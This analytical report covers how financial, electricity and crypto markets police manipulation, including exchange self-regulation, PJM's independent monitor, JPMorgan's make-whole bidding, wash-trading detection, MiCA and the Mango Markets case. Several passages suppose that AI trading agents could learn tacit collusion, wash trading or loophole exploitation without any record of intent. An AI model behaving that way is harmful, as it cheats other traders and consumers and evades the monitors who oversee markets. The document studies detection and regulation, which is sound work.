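1. Two for-profit exchanges, both SROs, compete for trading volume.
2. Investors trade on them through brokers.
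3. A broker knows how much money a trade really brought in. It can report a false figure to the investor and keep the difference.
4. Each exchange tries to deter this by announcing investigations and fining the brokers it catches.
5. An investigation is more likely to succeed if the exchange devotes more resources to monitoring or has better technology for it.

Suppose a broker sells a client's shares for $10,000, reports $9,900 and keeps the other $100. If the exchange catches one such lie in 20, the penalty must be at least $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If it catches only one in 100, the minimum rises to $10,000. The client may hear about the penalty but has little idea how likely the exchange is to catch a lie.

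Caglio and Pescatori find that competition between exchanges leads to a race to the bottom in enforcement when investors lack perfect information about how efficient the monitoring is and contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not cover every situation. Total welfare is then lower than it would be with a single monopoly exchange. If investors cannot tell good monitoring from bad, an exchange that pays for good monitoring will struggle to attract extra business with it, while a rival that does not pay for it saves money.

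This problem differs from the one in Yadav's article and needs a different remedy. Publishing the results of independent tests of each exchange's surveillance would help investors choose between exchanges, but it would do much less to stop one venue from free riding on another's surveillance.

Competition between exchanges can raise standards. *Competition among Exchanges* (Santos and Scheinkman, 2001) models the financial guarantees that traders must provide in case they default. In some of its examples, competing exchanges demand larger guarantees than a monopolist would, even though traders know more about their own credit than the exchanges do. But a guarantee is easier to check than the quality of surveillance, so this result offers only limited reassurance about surveillance.

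### Members or shareholders as owners

Most large exchanges used to belong to their members and now belong to shareholders. The SEC warned in 2004 that for-profit exchanges might spend too little on regulation. Reiffen and Robe, two economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, argue in *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges* (2008) that the change in ownership may have the opposite effect.

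In the model, brokers also know more than their customers about how a trade went. A broker-owned exchange aims to maximise its brokers' income, so it encourages honesty mainly by making honest work pay well, and investigates less often. Shareholders care less about brokers' income, so an exchange run for them relies more on investigations and punishment. When brokers differ from one another, a broker-owned exchange is also more likely to tolerate some cheating. Both kinds of exchange have to offer customers a good enough deal to keep them from trading elsewhere.

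That fits the NASD's record well, but Reiffen and Robe study how brokers treat their customers, and their conclusions do not extend to price manipulation. The government has usually handled manipulation cases on US futures exchanges, perhaps because it is better equipped to do so. Their model also includes only one exchange, so it leaves out the free riding that worries Yadav. Empirical studies that Reiffen and Robe review found lower trading costs or higher volumes after some exchanges changed their ownership, but did not measure enforcement.

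Changing a venue's owners can therefore remove the conflict of interest in members judging themselves, but the venue may still be unwilling to lose its best customers. Some US electricity markets address this second conflict by employing monitors who have no stake in trading volume.

### Watching several markets at once

Cumming and Johan surveyed exchanges and regulators on what they watch for. They sent questionnaires to 75 jurisdictions and received answers from 25, covering 16 exchanges and nine securities commissions. They counted the kinds of manipulation that each looked for within a single market and across markets, including across products, such as shares and options, and across exchanges and countries.

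Exchanges looked for a wider range of abuses within a single market than the commissions did, often including wash trades, faked orders and attempts to push the closing price. They did not look for a wider range across markets, and the commissions were more likely to share information, possibly because they did not see one another as competitors. Cumming and Johan found that cross-market surveillance worked much better where authorities shared information, but most of the jurisdictions lacked the experience or technology to carry out that surveillance properly.

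Broader cross-market surveillance was also correlated with more trading, at 0.77, compared with only 0.13 for surveillance within a single market (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Cumming and Johan suggest that almost any exchange can afford basic surveillance, so having it does little to distinguish an exchange, while cross-market surveillance is costly enough to win investors' confidence.

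This is weaker support for Mahoney than it first appears. Large, rich markets can afford better surveillance and would have more trading anyway. Cumming and Johan used statistical methods to separate the effect of surveillance on trading from the effect of trading on surveillance, but 25 cases is a small sample for such methods. Two thirds of the jurisdictions did not reply, and those with poor surveillance had good reason not to. The survey also recorded what authorities looked for, not what they caught.

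In a later review, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the regulators' international body, found the same gap. Thirteen jurisdictions had no automated surveillance of products that traded on several venues, and six did not regularly test or recalibrate their systems.

### Sharing the work and the bill

Pooling surveillance changes the calculation in the earlier example. If five venues split the $3 million cost equally and each receive 20% of the $10 million benefit, each pays $600,000 for a $2 million benefit. Traders also can't avoid scrutiny by moving between the five. But each venue would gain more by letting the other four pay, so a voluntary pool may not last.

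US exchanges can pool some of the work of policing their traders by hiring FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, as the exchange company BATS did in 2015. A shared contractor can compare trading on several exchanges and does not lose fees when a trader leaves one of them. But each exchange still decides how much work to buy, and Reiffen and Robe point out that an exchange inclined to underfund its own surveillance could underfund a contractor's too. An exchange can also take work back from FINRA, as the NYSE did with enforcement at the start of 2016.

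The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) pools the records themselves, and participation is compulsory. The SEC told the exchanges and FINRA in 2012 to plan this database and approved their plan in 2016. The CAT collects customer information and tracks orders for US shares and options across all markets, from placement through any change, cancellation or trade. In Yadav's example, investigators could use it to connect the sell orders on an exchange with the purchase in a dark pool.

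The CAT cost more than $500 million to build, and its original budget for 2025 alone was over $248 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. The market-making firm Citadel Securities and a trade group took the SEC to court over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding plan because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, as WatersTechnology's *CAT funding plan struck down by US appeals court* reports.

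The ruling put the system's finances in doubt. In its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025), CAT LLC, the company that runs the database, planned for $156.4 million in expenses and no revenue, because the SEC had not yet approved a new funding model. The company had $119.1 million in reserve, which would have run out around the end of September 2026.

That March, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) approved a temporary solution. For two years, the exchange or other SRO, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the charge on a trade, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC also approved cuts that it expected to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) lists a spending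 cap, slower processing and permission to delete data more than three years old. Deleting that data could hamper an investigation into a long-running practice like the odd-eighth custom.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC went much further and proposed to run the CAT itself. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that under the plan, 29 exchanges and associations would no longer be responsible for the system, and the SEC would ask Congress to fund it. Exchanges and brokers would send largely the same data directly to the SEC or a body it chose. FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe (another exchange company) and SIFMA, a trade group for the securities industry, had supported public funding earlier in the year. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so the existing arrangement remains for now.

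Public funding would end the argument over how to divide the bill among firms, and no exchange could gain by contributing less than its rivals. It would also make the record depend on Congress's annual spending decisions. The exchanges would still have to police their own traders, which requires data from other venues. Nasdaq and Cboe have asked for all SROs to have equal access. Without it, the exchanges that raise the first alerts would see only part of the full record available to the SEC.

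### Prediction markets as a current test

Prediction-market exchanges such as Kalshi are newer examples of venues that act as the first line of policing. Their customers trade event contracts, which typically pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The CFTC treats these contracts as derivatives, and the Commodity Exchange Act requires the exchanges that list them to prevent manipulation through their own surveillance and enforcement.

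In some ways these exchanges are better placed to police trading than a stock exchange. A trader who buys a contract on one of them normally has to sell or settle it there, so the exchange sees the trader's whole position in it. The exchange should also keep more of the benefit of policing the contract. But rival exchanges can list a contract on the same event, and a trader can split a large bet between exchanges to hide it.

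A more awkward problem is that the decisive evidence often lies outside the market. If a baseball pitcher bets on his own next pitch, the exchange's log shows a small, ordinary trade. The league knows who its players are and the exchange knows who placed the bet, so someone has to match the two. Katten's *Chairman Selig Goes to Capitol Hill*, a law firm's account of CFTC chairman Michael Selig's testimony to Congress on 16 April 2026, reports that the agency has signed an information-sharing agreement with Major League Baseball. This will help the exchanges only if the information reaches the people who review their trades.

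Selig also promised "zero tolerance" of fraud, manipulation and insider trading. He pointed to a new enforcement director who is a former federal prosecutor, and to surveillance tools that use AI. These plans are for the public regulator and do not show how well the exchanges police themselves.

The CFTC has sued Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois to establish that it alone has jurisdiction over event contracts on federally regulated exchanges. It also joined the Department of Justice in obtaining a temporary order that blocked Arizona's criminal case against Kalshi. If the CFTC wins, exchanges that earn money from trading will be the first to police it, and only the CFTC will check their work. In April, the agency was still working out its rules for these markets.

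## US electricity markets: an independent monitor

The monitors of US wholesale power markets earn nothing from trading, so they have less reason than a for-profit exchange to be lenient with the busiest traders. They examine power plants' offers, publish their findings and report suspected abuse to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), but they cannot punish manipulation themselves. Much of the protection comes from a rule that caps the offers of plants with market power before any wrongdoing occurs.

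### How a few power plants can set the price

In a wholesale power auction, each plant's owner offers an amount of electricity at a price. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has met demand, and the last accepted offer sets the price for everyone. An owner who asks for much more than a plant's costs risks leaving it idle, which normally keeps offers low. But power lines have limited capacity. Suppose a city needs 500 megawatts (MW) and its lines can bring in 400. Plants inside the city must supply the other 100 MW, even if power outside costs only $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh). If the operator cannot reach 100 MW without one company's plant, that company can ask for $300 per MWh, and every other plant in the city will receive $300 too.

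### Who employs the monitor

Grid operators under FERC's supervision have a market monitoring unit. FERC (2020) defines the violations that concern these units to include manipulation, breaches of market rules, and "inappropriate dispatch" (bad instructions to power plants) if it makes the market needlessly inefficient. A monitor may therefore have to criticise the operator as well as the traders.

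That caused trouble at PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and the power market in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Its monitor, the economist Joseph Bowring, was a PJM employee. In April 2007 he told a FERC conference that managers expected him to obey orders like any other employee. State regulators and consumer advocates then filed complaints against PJM.

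FERC's *Order on Offer of Settlement and Complaints* (2007) describes Bowring's allegations. He said that the chief operating officer had ordered him to remove a new section of his annual report that found one of PJM's smaller markets lacked the structure for competition. He kept the analysis but replaced his conclusion with a promise to make a recommendation later. He also said that PJM had stopped him from analysing an auction for New Jersey's utility regulator. PJM had proposed giving another department control of his database, which included his staff's own work. His full-time staff had fallen from 15 to 13 in three years.

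After reviewing more than 2,700 pages of documents, FERC found that PJM had not broken its rules. Bowring had also declined to say that it had. The chief operating officer said in an email that senior colleagues doubted his analysis and that he had changed it too late for internal review. FERC could not tell whether she wanted a different conclusion or a sounder one, but it concluded that the tension could compromise the monitor's work. FERC's uncertainty is a good argument for separating the monitor from PJM, because outsiders will struggle to distinguish quality control from pressure when the same managers could be responsible for either.

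FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement and Denying Rehearing* (2008) describes the separation that the parties negotiated. Bowring formed a company, Monitoring Analytics, which received a six-year contract to monitor the market from outside. Nobody may preview, edit or delay its findings. Its annual report goes to FERC, state regulators and PJM's board, managers and members at the same time, so PJM's managers cannot suppress it. Senior managers at the NASD, by contrast, could ignore a memo about dealers' harassment of rivals.

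PJM's customers pay for the monitor through a separate charge. PJM's board still reviews the budget and can propose replacing the monitoring company, but FERC must first agree that ending the contract is justified and approve the process for choosing a successor. PJM later tried to limit the monitor's authority, and FERC refused (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FERC Denies PJM's Effort to Limit Authority of its Independent Market Monitor*, 2019).

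### Capping offers without proving intent

PJM uses the three-pivotal-supplier test to find companies that could push up a local price. A company fails if the market could not meet demand without it and the two largest other suppliers.

Suppose the city that needs 100 MW from local plants has five companies that can provide 60, 40, 30, 30 and 20 MW, or 180 MW in total. To test one of the 30 MW companies, PJM removes its supply and that of the two largest companies. The remaining 50 MW is less than the city needs, so the company fails the test. The table also shows the results if the city needed only 55 MW from local plants.

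| Company tested | Other supply removed | Supply left | Result if need is 100 MW | Result if need is 55 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 40 and 30 MW | 50 MW | Fails | Fails |
| 40 MW | 60 and 30 MW | 50 MW | Fails | Fails |
| 30 MW | 60 and 40 MW | 50 MW | Fails | Fails |
| 20 MW | 60 and 40 MW | 60 MW | Fails | Passes |

When a company fails the market power test, PJM can replace its offer with a capped one. A common cap has been the plant's operating cost plus 10%. If running the plant costs $40 per MWh and the company asks for $300, PJM would enter $44 under this cap. The plant still receives the local market price if another plant sets it higher. PJM applies the caps, while the monitor watches how companies behave and recommends changes to the rules.

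Nobody has to show why the company asked for $300. It might have agreed on the price with its rivals, learned that they would not undercut it, or typed the wrong number. This makes the method attractive for AI agents, whose intentions are hard to establish. The cap would work the same way on an agent that had discovered tacit collusion by itself.

The test also fails companies that have done nothing wrong. In the example, no single company could dictate the city's price, because the others could supply 120 MW without the largest one. All five still fail because groups of them could. Suppliers asked FERC to end the test. In February 2009 FERC rejected their complaints but ordered PJM to reform the measures it applied to companies that failed, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC upholds PJM supplier test decision but requests modifications* (2009). A cap that is too low may also prevent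 a rarely used plant from covering its fixed costs, and the city may need that plant on the hottest day of the year.

Three is a somewhat arbitrary number. If seven companies each had 30 MW, removing any three would leave 120 MW and all seven would pass. Removing four would leave only 90 MW, so four companies acting together could still raise the price. Larger groups of human traders probably find it harder to coordinate. That assumption is less safe for agents built on the same model, which may respond to one another in similar ways without any contact.

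### JPMorgan's power plants

The best-known case from these monitors involved bids that the market's software accepted as cheap. Grid operators run one auction a day ahead and another shortly before delivery. If an operator books a plant and the market price is below the plant's asking price, the operator may pay the difference, known as a make-whole payment. In California, a plant could ask for up to twice its estimated cost of running at minimum output, the lowest level at which it could run reliably.

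FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) explains how a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan Chase used this rule. In September 2010 the subsidiary began asking about $90 per MWh for the minimum output of two gas-fired units in southern California, when market prices averaged $30 to $35. For any output above the minimum, it bid minus $30, offering to pay the operator to take the electricity.

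A plant might offer 90 MWh at $90 per MWh and another 100 MWh at minus $30. The average price is about $27, low enough that the software schedules the plant. In the later auction, JPMorgan asked for slightly more than the market price. The operator often bought the extra electricity elsewhere and left JPMorgan's units at their minimum output, for which it had to pay the full $90. On 22 September, one unit lost $34,605 at market prices but made $125,382 in profit after a make-whole payment.

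The California grid operator spotted JPMorgan's suspicious bidding in January 2011, about four months after it began, according to California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). When the monitor asked about the bids that spring, the traders said that they wanted the operator to select their units and to respond to the later market, but did not mention make-whole payments. The monitor already had the bids and payments, but it also wanted to know what the traders had expected to earn. It asked for JPMorgan's profit estimates in March and did not receive the trading desk's daily spreadsheets until October. The operator fined JPMorgan $486,000 for the delay, since it had the power to fine companies for late documents but not for manipulation.

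Changing the market's rules was much faster than punishing JPMorgan. On 25 March 2011 the operator asked FERC to close the first loophole, and FERC approved the change. JPMorgan then turned to other strategies. In one, it used low bids to get its plants scheduled until midnight, then asked for $999 per MWh for the next two hours, when the market price was about $12. The operator had to pay because the plants could not shut down instantly. In the Midwest, a similar strategy would have earned about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas if a human operator had not overridden the software.

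California and Midwest monitors referred the conduct to FERC several times, and FERC ordered a formal investigation in August 2011. The bidding under investigation ended in November 2012. JPMorgan started 10 of its 12 strategies while FERC's enforcement staff were investigating. On 30 July 2013, two and a half years after California noticed the problem, JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in alleged unjust profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

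FERC's rule against manipulation required evidence of intent, and JPMorgan's internal documents contained ample evidence. In a presentation, staff credited a "new asset optimization strategy" with capturing the make-whole payments, and in a spreadsheet they projected profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if the strategy continued. An AI agent could find the same loopholes without producing such documents. Every day the operators told JPMorgan which of its bids they had accepted and at what price, which is the feedback a learning program needs.

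Automatic limits saved California more than the settlement recovered. In 2012, California ISO paid the market rate to plants it needed for grid reliability, regardless of their bids. By its own estimate, this avoided $227 million in excess costs, almost all of it from JPMorgan's units. But the first loophole also involved a limit on bids, and JPMorgan stayed within it. Someone therefore has to look for flaws in the automatic rules themselves. Monitoring Analytics' *2024 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2025) lists this among the monitor's tasks.

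### Advice that the operator can ignore

Monitoring Analytics can publicly oppose PJM and recommend changes to its rules, but it cannot order PJM to make them. In November 2026 it joined state consumer advocates in urging PJM to postpone its December capacity auction, which pays plants to be available in future, until PJM had taken data centres out of its demand forecast. They warned that going ahead as planned could cost consumers billions of dollars and threaten reliability (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Two months earlier, the monitor of the Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator, had publicly urged FERC, which would make the decision, to reject a plan from the operator itself (Howland, 2026, *SPP’s ‘stop-gap’ resource adequacy plan for Western balancing area panned at FERC*).

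The capacity market also shows how much information a monitor may need. New Jersey legislators asked PJM what an abuse of market power in its auction would look like. About 1,444 MW of renewable and other plants that were exempt from having to take part had stayed out. PJM (2025) replied that a monitor should ask, at a minimum, whether staying out made sense for each plant alone and whether the plant's owner gained overall. An owner that gave up $1 million on one plant but earned an extra $3 million on its others because the price rose would have had a motive to withhold the first plant. PJM knew of no referrals to FERC over the matter.

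To answer the second question, the monitor needs to know everything the company owns. Monitoring Analytics starts with an unusually complete record because PJM runs the auctions and directs the plants across its region. A power plant can't easily move its sales to a rival grid for an afternoon, but an AI agent that sells digital goods may be able to switch venues in seconds.

The monitor is cheap for a market of this size. PJM billed $80.49 billion in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The monitor's first annual budget was $9.3 million, and even ten times that would be only about 0.1% of PJM's 2025 billing. A small market for AI agents would have far less trade over which to spread the cost of specialist staff and software.

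Electricity is also easier to monitor because it is a standard product. One MWh at a given place and hour is as good as another, and much of a gas plant's running cost is fuel. If producing one MWh takes 8 units of gas at $4 each, the fuel costs $32. A monitor can use such costs to calculate a competitive benchmark, so it does not have to treat every high price as suspicious. PJM's average energy price rose by 50% in 2025, from $33.74 to $50.73 per MWh, yet Monitoring Analytics judged the energy market's results competitive. It did not reach that conclusion about the capacity market that year, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) reports the same conclusion about the energy market for the first half of 2026.

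Costs are harder to measure in the capacity market, where a plant sells a promise to be available. Suppliers went to court over which risks they could include in their offers. According to Utility Dive, the court accepted FERC's view that they could not include the ordinary risks of the energy market, but also noted that the monitor's figure does not automatically replace a supplier's. The cost of selling a second-hand folding bike would be even harder to measure, because it has no fuel bill and only its owner knows how little they would accept for it. Offer caps would suit agents that sell something uniform with a measurable cost, such as computing time, much better than agents that haggle over one-off goods.

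## Crypto markets: direct trading on public ledgers

PJM's monitor knows who owns each power plant, and PJM runs the auction in which the plants sell. A decentralised crypto exchange has neither advantage, because traders deal through a program without giving their names and no company has to approve their orders. But every completed trade is recorded on a public ledger, so outsiders can study this market in more detail than Christie and Schultz could study Nasdaq.

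### How a formula sets the price

A decentralised exchange is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can use and that applies the same rules to everyone. Some match buyers' orders with sellers' orders. Others, called automated market makers, hold a pool of two assets and swap one for the other at a price set by a formula. People supply the assets to earn trading fees.

The best-known formula is x × y = k, where x is the number of tokens in the pool and y is the number of dollars (in practice stablecoins, tokens meant to be worth a dollar each). Trades leave k unchanged. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $10,000, so k is 10 million and the price, y divided by x, is $10. If an agent pays in $2,500, the pool holds $12,500 and must keep 10,000,000 ÷ 12,500 = 800 tokens, so the agent receives the other 200. The agent has paid an average of $12.50 per token, and the price for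 the next buyer starts at 12,500 ÷ 800, or about $15.63.

| Payment into the pool | Tokens received | Average price paid | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 9.9 | $10.10 | $10.20 |
| $1,000 | 90.9 | $11.00 | $12.10 |
| $2,500 | 200 | $12.50 | $15.63 |

In a pool ten times as large, the $2,500 order would raise the price only to $10.51. Prices in small pools are therefore easy to move, although traders who can buy the token for $10 elsewhere will soon sell it to the pool and bring the price back down.

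If the agent sells its 200 tokens straight back, it recovers its $2,500 and the price returns to $10. With a fee of 0.3% on each trade, the round trip costs about $12 and adds about $5,000 to the pool's trading volume. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) shows mathematically that a trader cannot profit from such a round trip through its own effect on the price. A manipulator can profit only from a trader who deals at the distorted price or from another market that relies on it.

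Pending orders on a blockchain are often public before they take effect, which makes the first of these easy to arrange. Suppose the agent sees a pending $1,000 buy order in the original pool and gets its own $2,500 order in first. The other buyer receives 59 tokens instead of 91. The agent then sells its 200 tokens for $2,870, a profit of $370 before fees. Traders call this a sandwich attack. The buyer can guard against it by setting a minimum number of tokens to accept, but no exchange staff will review the trade afterwards.

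### Estimating fake volume from trade sizes

Centralized exchanges such as Binance and Coinbase hold their customers' assets and record trades in their own databases. Outsiders can see the size and price of each reported trade but not the accounts behind it, so they have to look for statistical signs of wash trading.

*Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) used three tests to look for wash trading on 29 exchanges, based on trades in four major cryptocurrencies between July and November 2019.

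- First digits: in many natural collections of numbers, about 30% of figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9.
- Round sizes: people tend to trade in round amounts, so genuine trades should cluster there.
- Large trades: in most financial markets, trades become rarer with size in a regular pattern.

Cong and colleagues treated exchanges with a New York licence as regulated, and these showed the normal patterns. The better-known unregulated exchanges failed more than 20% of the tests, and the obscure ones failed more than 60%.

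Cong and colleagues estimated the amount of fake trading by comparing round and unrounded trades, because programs that generate wash trades rarely use round numbers. Suppose licensed exchanges have $3 of unrounded trades for every $1 of round ones, and an unlicensed exchange reports $1 million of round trades and $12 million of unrounded trades. At the licensed ratio, it would have only $3 million of unrounded trades, so the method counts the other $9 million, or 69% of the total, as fake. In the study itself, the estimates for unlicensed exchanges averaged 77.5% of reported volume.

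Those exchanges had a commercial motive, since customers look for busy markets. Cong and colleagues calculated that an exchange that faked 70% of its volume could move up 46 places in a popular ranking. In one case they cite, the Canadian exchange Coinsquare admitted in 2020 to about 840,000 wash trades. The Ontario Securities Commission alleged that the chief executive had ordered them and that the chief compliance officer had taken no steps to stop them.

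The estimate assumes that honest customers of an obscure exchange round their trades about as often as customers of a licensed one. Cong and colleagues tried to allow for differences between exchanges, but only three of the 29 were licensed, so the benchmark is narrow. The comparison also can't establish that licensing prevented wash trading, because an exchange that fakes most of its volume has good reason not to apply for a licence. Coinbase, a licensed exchange, later paid a fine over wash trading from several years earlier.

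### Following tokens around a loop

Public ledgers allow a more direct method. In *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, Victor and Weintraud (2021) studied IDEX and EtherDelta, two early exchanges on the Ethereum blockchain that matched traders' orders. They collected about nine million trades from 2017 to May 2020, along with the accounts on both sides of each trade.

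If account A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells 100 to C, and C sells 100 to A, the ledger shows three trades but nobody's holdings have changed. Victor and Weintraud looked for loops like this. Since a loop can arise by chance, they kept only groups of accounts that had formed one at least 100 times. They then searched each group's trades over an hour, a day and a week for sets that changed each account's holdings by no more than 1% of the average trade.

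| | IDEX | EtherDelta |
|---|---|---|
| Wash trades found | 213,029 | 69,711 |
| Trades by an account with itself | 28,193 | 58,791 |
| Accounts involved | 659 | 5,533 |
| Value | $83.5 million | $75.8 million |
| Share of tokens affected | 31.5% | 42.1% |

About one in ten tokens on EtherDelta had almost no genuine trading. Most of the wash trades there had the same account on both sides, and a simple rule in the exchange's program could have blocked them.

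By number, wash trades made up only 4% of trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta. These figures don't show that decentralised exchanges were cleaner than unregulated central ones, because Victor and Weintraud chose strict settings and describe their figures as a minimum, while Cong and colleagues tried to estimate the total. A fake trade on the ledger also costs a fee, whereas a central exchange can invent one in its own database for free. Trade sizes on IDEX and EtherDelta looked natural, so the statistical tests that exposed central exchanges would probably have missed the wash trading that Victor and Weintraud found in the account records.

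Automated market makers make the loops harder to find. Every trader's counterparty is the pool, so two accounts with the same owner never trade directly with each other. One can buy from the pool while the other sells to it, and the ledger will show what look like two unrelated customers. If their owner also supplied most of the pool's assets, most of the fees go back to that owner, so faking volume costs very little.

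### An address without an owner

Opening an Ethereum account costs practically nothing and requires no identification. An investigator trying to link two accounts has to rely on signs such as a common source of funds, similar trading hours or a lack of other trading partners. AI agents make these signs less reliable, because two strangers' agents may run on the same model and trade alike, and one owner could give each of a hundred agents a separate account and different habits.

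This limits what the ledger can show about collusion as well as wash trading. Ren and colleagues point out that no single firm's records can show whether agents are colluding or manipulating prices. A public ledger partly solves this problem by combining trades from every firm that uses it. But if ten accounts all stop selling below $12, a monitor who can't see the agents' messages cannot tell whether the accounts belong to ten competitors who reached an agreement, ten who did not, or one person.

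Investigators usually learn a trader's name when the money reaches a company that checks its customers' identities, such as a central exchange that pays out dollars. IDEX introduced its own identity checks in July 2019. Wash trading there was lower from then on, but it had been falling since the start of the year, and Victor and Weintraud think traders were moving to the newer exchanges with pools.

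### Who has the duty to watch in Europe

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) is fairly clear about companies' responsibility for monitoring. Article 92 requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes crypto transactions to have effective systems to prevent and detect market abuse, and to report reasonable suspicions to the national regulator without delay. The duty covers orders, cancellations and completed trades, as well as how the ledger works, including the process that decides which transactions are added to it. These rules have applied since 30 December 2024.

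A central exchange clearly has this duty, and a company that runs trading agents for customers probably does too. A person who uses their own agent to trade for themselves probably does not, because they are not arranging transactions professionally.

MiCA's ban on manipulation is broader and applies to anyone who trades a token that is listed on an EU trading platform, or that someone has asked to have listed on one, even if the trade happens elsewhere. But under the regulation's preamble, services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary" fall outside its scope. If an agent wash trades a listed token through a pool with no operator, the person behind the agent may be breaking the law, but nobody connected with the pool has to look for the abuse or report it.

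MiCA does not define "fully decentralised". Many supposedly decentralised exchanges have a company that maintains the website, a small team that can change the program, or a few large investors who control the votes on its future. Under the preamble, the rules still apply to a company when only part of its service is decentralised. Regulators could therefore apply the rules to many exchanges, but they would first have to establish who controls each one.

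### Suing a program's owners

The CFTC tested the question of control in its case against Ooki DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members use tokens to vote on how to run a program. The company bZeroX built software for trading with borrowed money and handed control of it to a DAO in August 2021. One of the company's founders told members that this would make the business "future-proof" against regulation.

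In September 2022 the company and its two founders agreed to pay $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO. Since the DAO had no office or directors, the judge let the agency deliver the lawsuit through the help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. He later ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association under California law and that the CFTC could sue it. The CFTC won by default in June 2023 after nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. The court imposed a $643,542 penalty, permanently banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website taken down.

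The Ooki DAO case established that handing a program over to its users does not necessarily exempt it from the law. But it is a weak precedent for market surveillance, because the charges concerned unregistered trading and a failure to identify customers, not a failure to catch manipulation, and no opposing lawyer challenged the CFTC's arguments at trial. Ooki DAO's members could also vote to change the program. If no one can change a program, a court has nobody to order to build a surveillance system.

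### Mango Markets

The Mango Markets case concerned a trader rather than the people behind a platform. Mango was a decentralised platform where users could bet on the price of its token, MNGO, and borrow against their winnings before closing the bet. In October 2022 the trader, Avraham Eisenberg, set up two accounts with opposite bets, as WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other platforms, which drove up its price.

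In a simplified example, one account bets that 100 million tokens priced at 4 cents each will rise, and the other bets that they will fall. If the price reaches 44 cents, the first account has a paper gain of $40 million and can borrow against it. Eisenberg borrowed this way, then sold his MNGO, which pushed the price down and let him also borrow against the second account. He took more than $100 million in total, nearly everything on the platform. Four days later he said on Twitter that he had carried out a "highly profitable trading strategy" and that his trades were legal.

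A jury convicted him in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation. On 23 May 2025 the judge overturned the verdict. He agreed that Eisenberg had manipulated the price, but ruled that prosecutors had failed to show that the commodities offences took place in New York. Eisenberg was not there at the time, and prosecutors had not shown that Mango or the other platforms were based there. One of the few links was a New York technology vendor that, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), had helped to identify the manipulation while working for AscendEX, a central exchange.

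The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud for a different reason. Mango had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay a loan, so he had not made a false statement to the platform. His bets had the market value that the program calculated. A platform whose only rules are in its code may make it harder to prosecute people who abuse it. Publishing a rule against manipulation would take almost no effort and could help prosecutors show that a trader had broken a promise.

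The judge's decision left open new commodities charges in another district, and prosecutors have appealed against the wire fraud acquittal. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that Mango's user guide did set conditions for borrowing. They also said that humans controlled the program and could pause it, as they did after the losses, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026. Eisenberg is serving four years in prison for an unrelated offence.

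The ledger recorded the Mango trades and Eisenberg publicly admitted to them, so prosecutors did not face the usual problem of anonymity. They still lost on the questions of where the trades took place and what the platform required of its users.

### What learning agents did with crypto prices

Eisenberg planned his trades, but a program could also learn a harmful strategy by trial and error. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) reports an October pilot study with three types of learning agent. An "arbitrageur" earned rewards for steady returns, and a "herd-follower" earned a bonus for following recent price movements. A "manipulator" earned a bonus every time it changed its position, as a rough stand-in for wash trading and front-running (trading ahead of someone else's order). It also learned to favour quick gains.

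The agents traded on historical hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. Every hour, each could buy, sell or do nothing, and its position could be uninvested, half invested or fully invested. The manipulators bought and sold mainly in response to short-term volatility, the time of day and their current position. They had the fewest hours with losses of more than 2%, but these losses lasted longest. Herd-followers had more frequent but shorter losses. Aldridge and colleagues suggest that surveillance should look for unusually high turnover and repeated cycling of orders, instead of treating all volatility as a warning sign.

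The manipulator agents did not manipulate the market, because each trained alone and its trades never moved the price. They had nobody to deceive and no way to create false demand. The losses were those of each agent's own strategy, not the market's. About half of the hourly records showed zero trading volume, so the researchers discarded volume, which is the figure wash traders try to inflate.

The evidence is limited even for the agents' own behaviour. It covers about 1,750 hours per currency, and the researchers judged the length of the bad spells by looking at charts. The paper is inconsistent about whether the results average five training runs per set-up or come from one run. Two of the arbitrageurs learned never to trade. The pilot suggests hypotheses about what to monitor, but it doesn't show that high turnover identifies a manipulator.

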